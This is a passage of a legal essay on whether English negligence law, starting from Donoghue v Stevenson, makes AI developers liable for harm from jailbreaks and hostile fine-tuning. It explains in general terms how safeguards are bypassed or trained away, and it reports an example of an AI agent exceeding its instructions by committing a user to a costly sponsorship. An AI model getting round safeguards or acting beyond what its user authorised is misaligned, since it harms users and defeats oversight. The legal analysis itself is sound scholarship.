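# Foreseeable misuse as a test of AI developers' liability: Donoghue v Stevenson applied to jailbreaks and third-party fine-tuning

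## What did Donoghue v Stevenson decide, and what are jailbreaks and fine-tuning?

The House of Lords' decision in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) is the basis of the modern law of negligence in Britain and much of the Commonwealth. Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. Before 1932 a manufacturer usually owed no such duty to anyone with whom it had no contract. After the decision, it could owe one to customers it had never met but could foresee injuring.

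Courts may now have to apply the same test to the developer of an AI model, meaning the organisation that trains the model and releases it or offers access to it. Some people get past a model's safety measures with a trick the developer already knows about, and others retrain the model until the measures stop working. English law has not settled whether the developer must then compensate anyone harmed as a result. Any answer has to start from Donoghue v Stevenson, which decided less than people often suppose.

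### The snail

On 26 August 1928, a friend ordered May Donoghue ice cream and ginger beer at the Wellmeadow Café in Paisley, near Glasgow. According to her account in the official law report, *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (Scottish Council of Law Reporting, 1932), the café owner poured some of the ginger beer over the ice cream from a dark opaque glass bottle, and she drank some. When her friend poured out the rest, a decomposing snail floated out. Donoghue claimed £500 from David Stevenson, the manufacturer named on the label, for shock and illness. She alleged that he left washed bottles where snails could reach them, had no proper system for inspecting bottles before filling them, and should have used clear glass so that an inspector could see inside.

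Donoghue sued the manufacturer because she had nobody else to sue. Taylor (2004), a retired Canadian judge, points out in *Mrs. Donoghue's Journey*, a history of the case, that if the friend had drunk the tainted ginger beer, the friend could have sued the café owner on their contract of sale, and the dispute would probably have gone unnoticed. Donoghue had bought nothing, so she had no contract with anyone. She also could not call the café owner careless, because he could not see into the bottle either.

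The older cases were mostly against Donoghue. On the usual reading, a maker owed no duty to anyone outside the contract unless the product was dangerous in itself, like a loaded gun or poison, or the maker knew it was dangerous. Ginger beer fit neither exception. The appeal court in Edinburgh had just rejected two claims over mice in ginger beer, and Donoghue's solicitor, whose firm had lost those cases, started hers within three weeks. Stevenson denied her story, but mainly argued that she had no claim even if it was true. The first judge rejected that argument, but the appeal court accepted it. Donoghue, who swore that she was not worth five pounds, then appealed to the House of Lords.

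Donoghue won by three votes to two. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, argued that a duty covering ginger beer would have to cover every manufactured article, and houses as well. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked. Lord Tomlin, who agreed with him, recalled an old warning that everyone hurt in a railway accident might sue the maker of the defective axle. Lord Buckmaster also endorsed a Scottish judge's worry that a firm selling all over the country would face claims it "could not possibly investigate or answer". A developer with users around the world could make the same complaint today.

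The majority, Lords Atkin, Thankerton and Macmillan, decided a preliminary point of law. They assumed that Donoghue's allegations were true and asked only whether, on those facts, Stevenson owed her a duty. She still had to prove the allegations. According to Scottish Archives for Schools, the hearing was due in January 1933, but Stevenson died in 1932 and the parties settled. Taylor puts the payment from Stevenson's executors at £200. He also rejects a story, which two English appeal judges repeated, that a trial had found no snail in the bottle, since no trial took place. The leading case on manufacturers' carelessness therefore contains no finding that Stevenson was careless, and it gives little guidance on how much care is enough.

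### A broad principle and a narrow rule

Lord Atkin's speech contains two statements of law that differ greatly in scope. The famous one, the neighbour principle, requires you to take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that you can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure your neighbour. Your neighbours are people "so closely and directly affected" by your act that you ought to have had them in mind when you acted.

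The neighbour principle requires reasonable foreseeability and closeness, which lawyers call proximity. A risk is reasonably foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it as real at the time. Lord Atkin said that proximity means more than physical distance. The principle's wording does not depend on goods or factories, so it can apply to the release of an AI model without any argument about whether a model is a "product".

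Lord Atkin limited the principle, though. He said that much of the conduct a moral code would condemn gives the injured person no claim, because the law has to limit who can sue and for what. He also warned judges against stating propositions more widely than the case needs, and said that only the actual decision in a case should carry authority.

The actual decision in the ginger beer case rests on something much tighter, which is best called the manufacturer's rule. A manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of reasonable care if

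- it sells its products in a form which shows that it means them to reach the consumer as they left the factory,
- there is no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination, a check by someone between maker and user that could be expected to reveal the danger, and
- it knows that carelessness in preparing the product will result in injury to the consumer's life or property.

Taylor argues that the decision stands for this rule alone, and Lord Atkin's cautions support him. The court in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* later extended the rule beyond food and drink, applying it to garments even though someone might have tampered with them in the shop, according to a summary by Casemine, a legal database.

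The other two judges in the majority explained why the sealed bottle mattered. Lord Thankerton reasoned that Stevenson had deliberately prevented anyone from interfering with or examining the drink, and had thereby put himself in a direct relationship with whoever drank it. Lord Macmillan accepted that goods could become defective after leaving the maker's hands, through no fault of the maker, and thought it might be a good general rule to treat responsibility "as ceasing when control ceases". But a maker who seals the container keeps control, in his sense, until the consumer opens it. Stevenson therefore still had control when the bottle reached the café in Paisley, even though he no longer physically held it, because he had sealed it so that nobody else could touch the contents.

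In the same speech, Lord Macmillan also said that "the categories of negligence are never closed", which lawyers like to quote when they want to extend the case to new technology.

### From duty to damages

A duty of care is the first of five things that a claimant, the person who sues, must establish in a negligence claim. Donoghue v Stevenson shows what each involves.

1. Duty: did the defendant owe this claimant a duty of care? Stevenson did, if the bottle reached Donoghue sealed and opaque, as she said.
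2. Breach: did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person in the same position? Lord Macmillan thought that no reasonable jury would hesitate to call it careless to store bottles within reach of snails and fill them without adequate checks.
3. Causation: did the carelessness bring about the harm, with no intervening act (a later free act, usually someone else's) to break the link? Donoghue had to show that the snail was in the bottle when it left the factory and that it made her ill, whereas Stevenson blamed her own poor health.
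4. Remoteness: was the harm of a kind that the defendant could reasonably foresee? Illness from a contaminated drink plainly was.
5. Recoverable damage: is the loss one for which courts award compensation? Physical illness is, while disappointment at a spoiled treat would not have been.

Foreseeability matters at more than one step in this list. It helps to decide whether a duty exists, affects how much care is reasonable, and limits which consequences the defendant pays for. A claimant can therefore win on foreseeability at one step and lose on it at another. The last step also matters more for AI than it did in Donoghue, because people defrauded with the help of an AI model have usually lost only money. The manufacturer's rule covers injury to life or property, and Taylor reads the neighbour principle as covering personal injury and physical damage but not purely financial losses.

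Donoghue would also have had to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Lord Macmillan refused to presume carelessness from the presence of a snail, and he excluded from the duty pure accidents that happen despite every care. This separates negligence from strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not be liable in negligence, even if its model still helped someone do harm.

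### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on very broad data so that it can serve many purposes and other people can adapt it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through the model. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so the developer doesn't write the model's abilities in by hand. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Finally, the developer combines the model with other components, such as a chat interface and content filters, to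 make a usable system.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights. Filters that block dangerous requests or answers are part of the system around the model, while monitoring and account bans depend on the developer's staff and servers. A person who obtains only the weights therefore gets the trained refusals but not the other safeguards.

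Developers use these layers together because each sometimes fails. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. That figure dates from November 2025 and describes skilled attackers, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do with a current model. But it makes it hard for a developer to claim surprise when a safeguard fails.

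A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. Jailbreaks are possible largely because most safeguards steer a model away from using some of what it has learned but don't remove that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective at resisting hostile retraining than defences added afterwards. Removing them may also weaken some of the model's useful abilities, which is one reason a developer might reasonably hesitate to do it.

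A known jailbreak is one that the developer has found, been told of, or could have learned of from public sources. Donoghue v Stevenson gives some support for including the last group, though it may seem harsh to treat a developer as knowing something its staff never read. In that case, Lord Macmillan quoted an earlier judge's view that a supplier who is ignorant of a danger only because he neglected his opportunities to learn of it is in the same position as one who knows.

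### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Unlike a jailbreak, it changes the model's weights, so the result is in a real sense a different model from the one the developer supplied. Most fine-tuning is harmless. For example, a hospital group might train a general model on X-ray images to make it better at reading them. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pre-training, so many organisations that could never build a foundation model can adapt one.

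Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes deliberately. Researchers have shown that people can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that benign training data can also erode safeguards unintentionally. The hospital group could end up with a model that reads X-rays well but refuses dangerous requests less reliably than before, and might never notice. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models, co-wrote the framework, so this published warning is some evidence of what a reasonable developer now foresees.

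### Three ways to release a model

How much a developer can do about either kind of misuse depends on how it released the model.

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The developer can read this traffic, subject to its privacy promises. It can also fix a weakness for every user at once, close an account or withdraw the model. But it may not know how the answers are used. For example, it may see a request for a persuasive letter and never learn that the letter was sent to a pensioner as part of a fraud.

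Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer creates and runs the altered version on its own servers. Because the altered version stays there, the developer can in principle inspect the examples, test the result before anyone uses it, and shut it down later. The developer would have to test the altered model as well as inspect the examples, because innocent-looking data can weaken safeguards.

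An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. Tse and colleagues note that the developer can no longer decide who has access, monitor how people use the model, or roll back a release. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it. Websites that host models can remove versions altered for harmful purposes, but they can't remove copies already on private machines. Tampering with the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now limits it mainly to well-resourced groups. But once one such group has altered a model, it can share that version with any number of people.

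| Form of release | What the developer can still see | What it can still change | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Requests, answers and accounts, but little of what happens afterwards | The model and its filters, for all users at once | A request, an account or the whole service |
| Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | Requests, answers and accounts, plus the customer's training data | The original model, its filters and the limits on customer training | A training job, an altered version or an account |
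| Open-weight | Almost nothing about private use | Future versions only | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

For an open-weight model, nearly all the useful precautions come before release. The developer can filter the training data, test what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and release it to small groups first. OpenAI ran such tests on its gpt-oss models and reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high-risk capability.

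### Where the analogy strains

The snail, if there was one, was Stevenson's own fault, was hidden in a product nobody had altered, and injured the person he had made the drink for. Misuse of an AI model differs on each point. Another person chooses to do harm. The victim is often a stranger who never used the model, so she is not a "consumer" under the manufacturer's rule and has to rely on the neighbour principle, with the limits Lord Atkin placed on it. After fine-tuning, the model is no longer the same as when it left the developer. An open-weight release is nearly the opposite of a sealed bottle, because the developer publishes the weights so that other people can examine and change the model.

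Not every difference helps the developer. A jailbreak exploits a weakness that existed when the developer released the model, and the victim had no more chance of finding it than Donoghue had of seeing through the brown glass of the bottle. The developer of a hosted model also has far more control at the moment of harm than Stevenson had over his ginger beer, so Lord Macmillan's link between responsibility and control counts against the developer. With an open-weight model, the same link favours the developer and would reward it for giving up control. A court might well avoid that awkward result by asking whether the release was itself careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

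The judges in *Donoghue v Stevenson* discussed one case that looks more like misuse. In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), a man sent a servant girl of thirteen or fourteen to fetch his loaded gun. She pointed it at a small boy and pulled the trigger, and the court held the gun's owner liable. Lord Macmillan cited the case to show how much care the law requires of anyone who hands out loaded firearms. But the owner was at fault for entrusting a gun to a child who could not be expected to handle it safely. An adult who deliberately uses an AI model to defraud or injure someone knows what he is doing, and *Donoghue v Stevenson* does not settle whether the model's developer is liable for his actions.

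## What exactly has to be foreseeable, and in how much detail?

Before a court considers a developer's argument that the attacker who used its model is to blame, it has to decide whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen what happened. The result can depend on how precisely the court describes what had to be foreseeable, because almost any developer could foresee some misuse of its model but hardly any could foresee the exact prompt, victim and injury. What has to be foreseeable also differs at each step of a negligence claim.

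### A person, a risk and a kind of damage

At the duty step, the court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have had someone like the claimant in mind. The best-known illustration is the 1928 American case of *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad Co.*, which Abungu (2026) recounts in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on AI agents and American negligence law. A railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, a distant bystander. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have predicted that the guard's act would endanger a person standing where she stood.

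At the breach step, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have done something about the risk. The injury that followed matters much less. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Likewise, a developer that releases a model with weak safeguards is just as careless if nobody misuses it, although nobody will then have a reason to sue.

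At the remoteness step, the court asks whether the kind of damage was foreseeable. Most of the argument about how much detail must be foreseeable occurs at this step, but it can also occur at the duty step. It harms claimants more there, because a judge can end the case before anyone has examined what the developer did.

### Why foreseeable harm does not always create a duty

Courts have often refused to find a duty even where the harm was easy to foresee. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then taken it over. Caparo said that it had relied on accounts which Fidelity's auditors had checked carelessly. As in *Donoghue*, the House of Lords assumed that the allegations were true and decided only whether a duty existed. It held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty over its share purchases, even if they knew that Fidelity was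 exposed to a takeover bid, because Parliament required audits to help shareholders exercise their rights at company meetings, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

Lord Bridge said in *Caparo* that a duty requires foreseeable damage, proximity between the parties, and a situation in which the court considers a duty "fair, just and reasonable". Lower courts turned these requirements into a test for every negligence claim. The UK Supreme Court corrected them in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Police officers had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail woman of 76, while struggling with a suspected drug dealer. The Court of Appeal applied the supposed *Caparo* test and thought it would not be fair to impose a duty on the police. The Supreme Court found in Robinson's favour.

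Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, explained that *Caparo* had rejected the idea of a single test. Where earlier cases have established a duty, such as a manufacturer's duty to consumers or a driver's to other road users, the judge applies it without asking again whether it is fair. If the kind of case is new, the judge looks for the closest analogies in existing law and weighs the reasons for and against a duty.

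Both sides in a misuse claim could quote *Robinson*. A claimant with physical injuries would argue that ordinary principles apply because the developer's own act, releasing the model, foreseeably hurt her. The developer would reply that the manufacturer's rule has never covered a stranger attacked with the product, and that people generally owe no duty to stop others from doing harm. A court would probably treat the claim as novel, at least the first time. The developer could then argue about fairness as well as foreseeability, for example by pointing to the benefits of open release.

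Lord Reed also discussed *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire*, which arose from a series of murders. The murderer would foreseeably kill again if the police failed to catch him, but the House of Lords held that they owed his potential victims no duty to take reasonable care to do so. Lord Keith stressed that foreseeable harm was not enough by itself.

English judges once came close to treating foreseeability as enough to establish a duty of care. Under the two-stage approach in *Anns v Merton London Borough Council* (1978), foreseeable harm created a duty unless public policy excluded or limited it. Lord Reed described how courts then struggled to contain liability, particularly for financial loss.

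### Victims who lose only money

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to her property. Negligence law generally does not compensate for it, however foreseeable it was. According to the Estates Gazette's report of *D F Estates Ltd v Church Commissioners for England*, a case about defective building work, the House of Lords has since tied the duty in *Donoghue* to physical danger, much as Taylor does.

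*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows that the rule can treat equally foreseeable losses from a single accident differently. Contractors digging up a road cut the cable that powered a steel factory. The power cut spoiled the metal in the furnace and prevented four more melts. According to the report on judy.legal, a case-law database, the contractors hardly disputed the £400 of profit lost on the spoiled melt, because that loss followed from physical damage, but they did dispute the £1,767 of profit lost on the other four. The trial judge awarded everything, but the Court of Appeal struck out the £1,767.

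Suppose a jailbroken model writes the letters that persuade a pensioner to transfer her savings to a fraudster. The rule would defeat her claim even if she proved that the developer knew fraudsters were using the jailbreak.

Her claim fits the exceptions poorly. In *Caparo*, the House of Lords limited liability for economic loss caused by careless statements to cases where the maker knew the recipient and the specific purpose of the statement, and the recipient relied on it. The pensioner relied on the fraudster, and the developer had never heard of her. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's own financial advice has a better chance, but that claim would concern the model's errors, not misuse. The strongest negligence claims over misuse will therefore come from people who suffer bodily injury or damage to physical property.

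### Oil, lamps and a rotten boat

For those claimants, the leading authority on remoteness is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* after the ship. Furnace oil from the ship spilled into Sydney Harbour and drifted to a wharf where men were welding, then caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence the people responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, treated fire damage as a separate kind of damage from fouling and held that the ship's charterer did not have to pay for the fire damage.

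If courts always separated kinds of damage so strictly, developers would rarely have to pay for misuse. Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords was more generous. Workmen had left a manhole open, guarded only by a tent and paraffin lamps. A child climbed down the hole and, after coming out, knocked a lamp into it, causing an explosion that burned him. The judges allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury to a child playing near a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion that caused them.

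Courts treat burns from an explosion and burns from a flame as the same kind of damage, but a fouled wharf and a burnt wharf as different kinds, partly because they describe bodily injury more broadly than damage to property. Abungu cites *Hughes* among the British cases in which courts apply remoteness in a way that favours people with personal injuries. But judges have no formula for how broad the description should be, and they can disagree about the same accident.

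In *Jolley v Sutton*, a council had left an abandoned, rotten boat on its land. Two boys jacked it up to repair it, the jack went through the rotten wood, and the boat fell on one of them, who was 14. The Court of Appeal thought it foreseeable that younger children would play on the boat and fall through the wood, but not that older boys would try to repair it. It held that the council had been negligent but was not liable for the boy's injuries (O'Hanlon, *Law report*, 1998). The House of Lords restored his claim in 2000. It described the risk as children meddling with the boat and hurting themselves in some way, which covered what happened to him.

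The reason for choosing the broader description in *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* is useful for AI cases. According to the Law Gazette, the council admitted that it should have removed the boat because small children might suffer minor injuries. Guarding against the wider risk would therefore have cost it nothing extra. The case summary on the legal website swarb.co.uk adds that leaving a derelict boat there had no social value, and that the council was liable for an injury that was foreseeable but not particularly likely.

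Suppose a developer knows of a jailbreak that makes its model produce abusive messages, and ought to block it for that reason alone. If someone uses the same jailbreak to get instructions for making a poison, the developer may say that it never expected that use. A claimant could answer, relying on *Jolley*, that the fix the developer was already obliged to make would have prevented both uses. This answer is weaker if the fix would have blocked only the abusive messages or made the model noticeably worse for honest users.

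### A foreseeable theft and an unforeseeable injury

The Supreme Court of Canada was much less willing to generalise in *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018). One night in July 2006, in Paisley, Ontario, two boys aged 15 and 16 who had been drinking and smoking marijuana went looking for valuables in unlocked cars. At Rankin's Garage they found a Toyota with its keys in the ashtray. The older boy, who had never driven on a road, took the car and crashed it, and his passenger suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury held the garage 37% responsible, the driver's mother 30%, the driver 23% and the passenger 10%.

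The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the claim against the garage by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the garage should have foreseen a theft. Witnesses had described unlocked cars with keys in them, an earlier theft from the garage, and frequent thefts in the area. But there was no evidence to suggest that a thief would drive dangerously, or that the likely thieves were teenagers. Justice Karakatsanis wrote that the risk of injury was "a step removed" from the risk of theft, and that the claimant needed evidence to connect the two.

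She contrasted other Canadian cases in which such evidence existed. In one, the driver left a car running near bars just after closing time, and a man who had been drinking took it. In another, a dealership knew that inexperienced young people had probably stolen keys to its cars, and one of them came back, took a car and killed a pedestrian. In a third, boys stole insecticide from an unlocked shed to use as stink bombs, and the owner's employees knew that children used the area as a shortcut.

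Justice Brown, dissenting, thought the majority should have left the question of how the injury came about to the remoteness stage. In his view, the duty stage sets a low threshold, and the injured boy had only to show that leaving the keys in unlocked cars could foreseeably lead to physical injury in some way. Justice Brown also found it unrealistic to say that the garage should have foreseen theft but not theft by a minor.

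English courts do not have to follow either opinion, and the dissent is closer in spirit to *Jolley*, but a developer would cite the majority. A known jailbreak is rather like a key left in a car, because the developer can foresee that somebody will use the model without permission. The claimant must still connect that use with bodily injury, and the connection depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. Injury is not foreseeable from a jailbreak that makes a model swear, but it is much easier to foresee from one that the developer's own testers have used to obtain accurate instructions for a nerve agent.

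The Supreme Court of Canada also warned judges against hindsight. A claimant must show what a reasonable person would have foreseen before the accident, so a boy injured in 2006 could not rely on a police campaign that began in 2007 to make people lock their cars. Dates will matter in the same way for AI. A new type of jailbreak discovered in June does not make a January release careless, but a developer that still offers the same model in July is in a weaker position.

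### One misuse at three levels of detail

In a hypothetical case, a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He uses the ransomware against a hospital. The staff can't open patients' records for two days, and a nurse gives one patient a drug listed in her records as an allergy. The patient survives with permanent injuries and sues the model's developer. A catering firm that lost two days' sales in the hospital also sues the developer.

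Abungu predicts that claimants will describe the risk from AI in general terms, while defendants will focus on the particular chain of events. The patient's case looks quite different depending on which description is used.

| What had to be foreseeable? | Could the developer foresee it? | Effect on the patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone will misuse it" | Yes, as could the developer of any capable model | Very little, because it suggests no particular precaution and no link to bodily injury |
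| "Someone will use it for malware" | Very probably, especially if the developer trained the model to refuse such requests | It identifies a risk to guard against, but she still has to connect malware with injury |
| "This method will produce this attack" | The method, if the jailbreak was known; the hospital and the drug, almost certainly not | If the court requires all of this, she loses |

The first description is too vague to be of much use. If it were enough, foreseeability would exclude nobody, since everything would count as foreseeable to the developer of any general-purpose model. It also gives the developer no guidance other than not to release the model.

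The third description requires more than English law does. The workmen in *Hughes* did not have to foresee an explosion, and the council in *Jolley* did not have to foresee a repair project. The patient should not have to prove that the developer could foresee the hospital, the nurse or the allergy. But if the developer did know the method, she would want to prove it even though the law does not require her to, because that knowledge would be strong evidence of breach.

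The second description is close to the right one, but *Rankin's Garage* suggests that it should also include a risk of physical harm, because much malware only steals money or data. The patient would do better to say it was foreseeable that someone would use the model to disrupt services on which people's physical safety depends. She could cite the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. An English court would probably accept a description at about this level of detail, although no reported English decision on AI misuse confirms this.

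None of this would help the catering firm, because its loss, though at least as foreseeable as the patient's injury, is purely economic. The hospital's claim for the cost of restoring its files is harder to predict, because the hospital would have to persuade the court that locking the files damaged its property.

The developer's safeguards could also become evidence against it. A developer that trained its model to refuse requests for malware would struggle to argue that it could not foresee malware. In *Rankin's Garage*, the judges disagreed about what similar evidence showed. The owner had testified, falsely in the jury's view, that he always locked the cars and kept the keys in a safe. Justice Brown thought this supported a finding that a reasonable person would have foreseen injury, whereas the majority thought it showed only that the owner had theft in mind. A developer's published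 risk assessment may be stronger evidence, because it often names the harm that the developer fears as well as the misuse.

### Can developers foresee failures as a class?

Most academic debate about AI and foreseeability concerns models that go wrong by themselves. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and they can't list everything that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might do. Some scholars conclude that the harm such a system causes will often be legally unforeseeable.

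The usual reply is that only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) attributes to the legal scholar Lior the argument that alignment failures, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, are foreseeable as a class even if no one can foresee the particular instance. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably anticipate the general risk, and that Maarten Herbosch thinks it enough that a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. These views are consistent with *Hughes* and *Jolley*.

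Abungu would have courts recognise a broad category of harm at the duty step, covering any personal injury that results from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Some American courts, including New York's, instead examine the facts of each case closely before they recognise a duty. Suppose an AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In such a court, the family might have to show at the outset that this particular scheduling error was foreseeable, and could lose before a jury heard the case. Under Abungu's proposal, developers could still argue at the later steps that they took reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

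The proposal would change less in England, because part of its purpose is to get cases past the judge to a jury, and English negligence trials almost never have juries. But English judges can also dismiss a claim early because no duty exists, so a broad category would still give claimants time to obtain the developer's test results and internal messages.

To justify the change, Abungu argues that opacity and autonomy result from developers' choices. Developers could use simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but they choose neural networks because those perform better. In Abungu's view, they should not then escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability they chose. The argument has some merit, but it makes the choice sound easier than it is. No decision tree can do what a large language model does, so the alternative is often to build a different product or none.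 Abungu partly concedes this by accepting that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from the benefits.

### From a model's errors to human misuse

The class-level argument also applies to misuse, and is probably stronger there. Alignment failures can surprise everyone, but fraud, malware and poisoning are old crimes with familiar victims, and developers test for many of them before release. A developer might not know which prompts will defeat its safeguards, but it has a good idea of what people will ask for once the safeguards fail.

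Abungu's argument about design choices applies only partly to misuse. It suits jailbreaks fairly well, because developers can't fully predict how their models will respond and so can't predict every successful jailbreak. It applies less well to a stranger who deliberately retrains a model to remove its refusals. That danger comes from the stranger's purpose and the developer's decision to let people alter the weights, and it would exist even if everyone understood the model perfectly. Abungu includes misuse in the proposed category, but also expects juries to consider whether someone has fine-tuned a model so heavily that its developer should no longer be liable.

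Yao raises a different objection, that the class-level argument may establish that a developer owed some duty but does not divide fault among several parties. In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Everyone involved could have foreseen that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but that does not help a court decide how to share the bill between the user and the developer. Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

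That method is much less useful for deliberate misuse. The log would show that the model followed the criminal's instructions when he asked for ransomware. This would establish his fault, but not how much blame belongs to the companies that made his crime easier. One company might train a model, another fine-tune it, a third distribute the altered version and a fourth build it into an app. Each could foresee malware as a class, but they differ in what they knew about this version of the model and what they could have done about it. A court would have to consider those differences to divide the blame.

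Courts are used to dividing blame. In *Rankin's Garage*, the jury assigned 37% to the garage and 30% to the driver's mother. Foreseeability decided whether the garage was liable at all, but it could not explain those percentages. In England, a claimant who suffers a single injury through the fault of several defendants can usually recover the whole sum from any one of them, who must then seek contributions from the others. Criminals who use ransomware are hard to find and seldom pay damages, so a developer found liable may have to pay the share of the person who meant to do the harm.

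## When is a maker answerable for a stranger's deliberate wrong?

Under English law, nobody generally owes a duty to prevent harm that someone else deliberately causes, even if the harm was easy to foresee. A developer that might have to pay a criminal's share of the damages will rely on this rule to argue that it should not be liable for his crime at all. A person injured through the misuse of an AI model has to bring her claim within an exception to the rule or persuade the court that the rule does not cover her case.

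The criminal's choice can defeat the victim's claim on either duty or causation. On duty, the developer will argue that it had no obligation to protect her from him. On causation, it will argue that his decision was an intervening act that broke the link between its carelessness and her injury. Judges have not always kept these arguments apart, and the same facts often decide both.

### Why a foreseeable crime usually creates no duty

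In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang 999 and said that her former partner had threatened to come back and kill her. The police gave the call too low a priority, and he had stabbed her to death by the time they arrived. Her call had made the killing highly foreseeable, but the Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence.

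Lord Toulson, for the majority, distinguished between requiring people to take care when they do something that may hurt others and making them liable for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. Lord Hoffmann had given fuller reasons for the distinction in *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a case about a dangerous road junction. He said that a duty to protect other people restricts your freedom more than a duty to be careful in what you do. It is also somewhat arbitrary, because many people may have been able to help, and the one who is sued can reasonably ask why the claimant chose him. He also gave an economic reason, which was that although an activity should usually bear its own costs, this does not justify making a person who is doing nothing spend money for someone else's benefit.

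These reasons suit a bystander much better than a business. A developer builds the model and offers it to the public, so the harm done through misuse is one of the costs of its activity. The economic reason therefore arguably counts against the developer.

The UK Supreme Court gave the current statement of the rule in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). In March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice into a ditch. Police officers put up a sign to slow the traffic, cleared the debris and left, taking the sign with them. About twenty minutes later another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died. The court assumed these facts were true and held unanimously that the police had owed Tindall no duty. The police had been ineffective, but given what they knew and could have known, they were not answerable for making the road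 more dangerous than if they had never come.

The judgment depends on a distinction between making matters worse and failing to help. To apply it, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. The Supreme Court gave the example of a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake. This looks like a mere omission, but the driver's activity as a whole includes bringing the car there, and without it there would have been no accident, so the driver owes a duty. Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows, who wrote the judgment, also stated the rule more generally. A person must take care not to expose others to unreasonable and reasonably foreseeable risks of physical harm that the person's own conduct creates, but generally need not protect them from risks that arise independently of that conduct, including risks from other people.

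A developer would compare itself to the police, arguing that the criminal created the danger and that leaving a jailbreak unfixed was only a failure to give help it never owed. The claimant would compare the developer to the driver, because it was running the model throughout and the attack would not have happened otherwise. The claimant's comparison seems better to me, but on its own it would extend liability too far.

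Nobody thinks a manufacturer owes a duty to everyone stabbed with one of its kitchen knives, even though those knives could not have been used if it had never made them. Beyond that causal link, a court would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable and whether the criminal alone is responsible for the harm he chose to cause. The established exceptions are the best guide to how it would decide.

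The Supreme Court took as its starting point a list of exceptions by two academic lawyers, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. On their account, you may have to protect someone from a danger you did not create if you

- have assumed responsibility for protecting her,
- have done something that stops another person from protecting her,
- have a special level of control over the danger, or
- have a status that carries an obligation to protect her.

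The list leaves out people who created the danger themselves, because the general rule never protected them. Much of the argument about AI misuse will therefore be about who created the danger.

### Control over the wrongdoer

On the night of 21 September 1962, seven boys from a Borstal, an institution for young offenders, escaped from a training exercise on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. The three officers in charge had gone to bed, against their instructions. The boys took a yacht and ran it into another moored nearby, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, which was answerable for the officers' carelessness.

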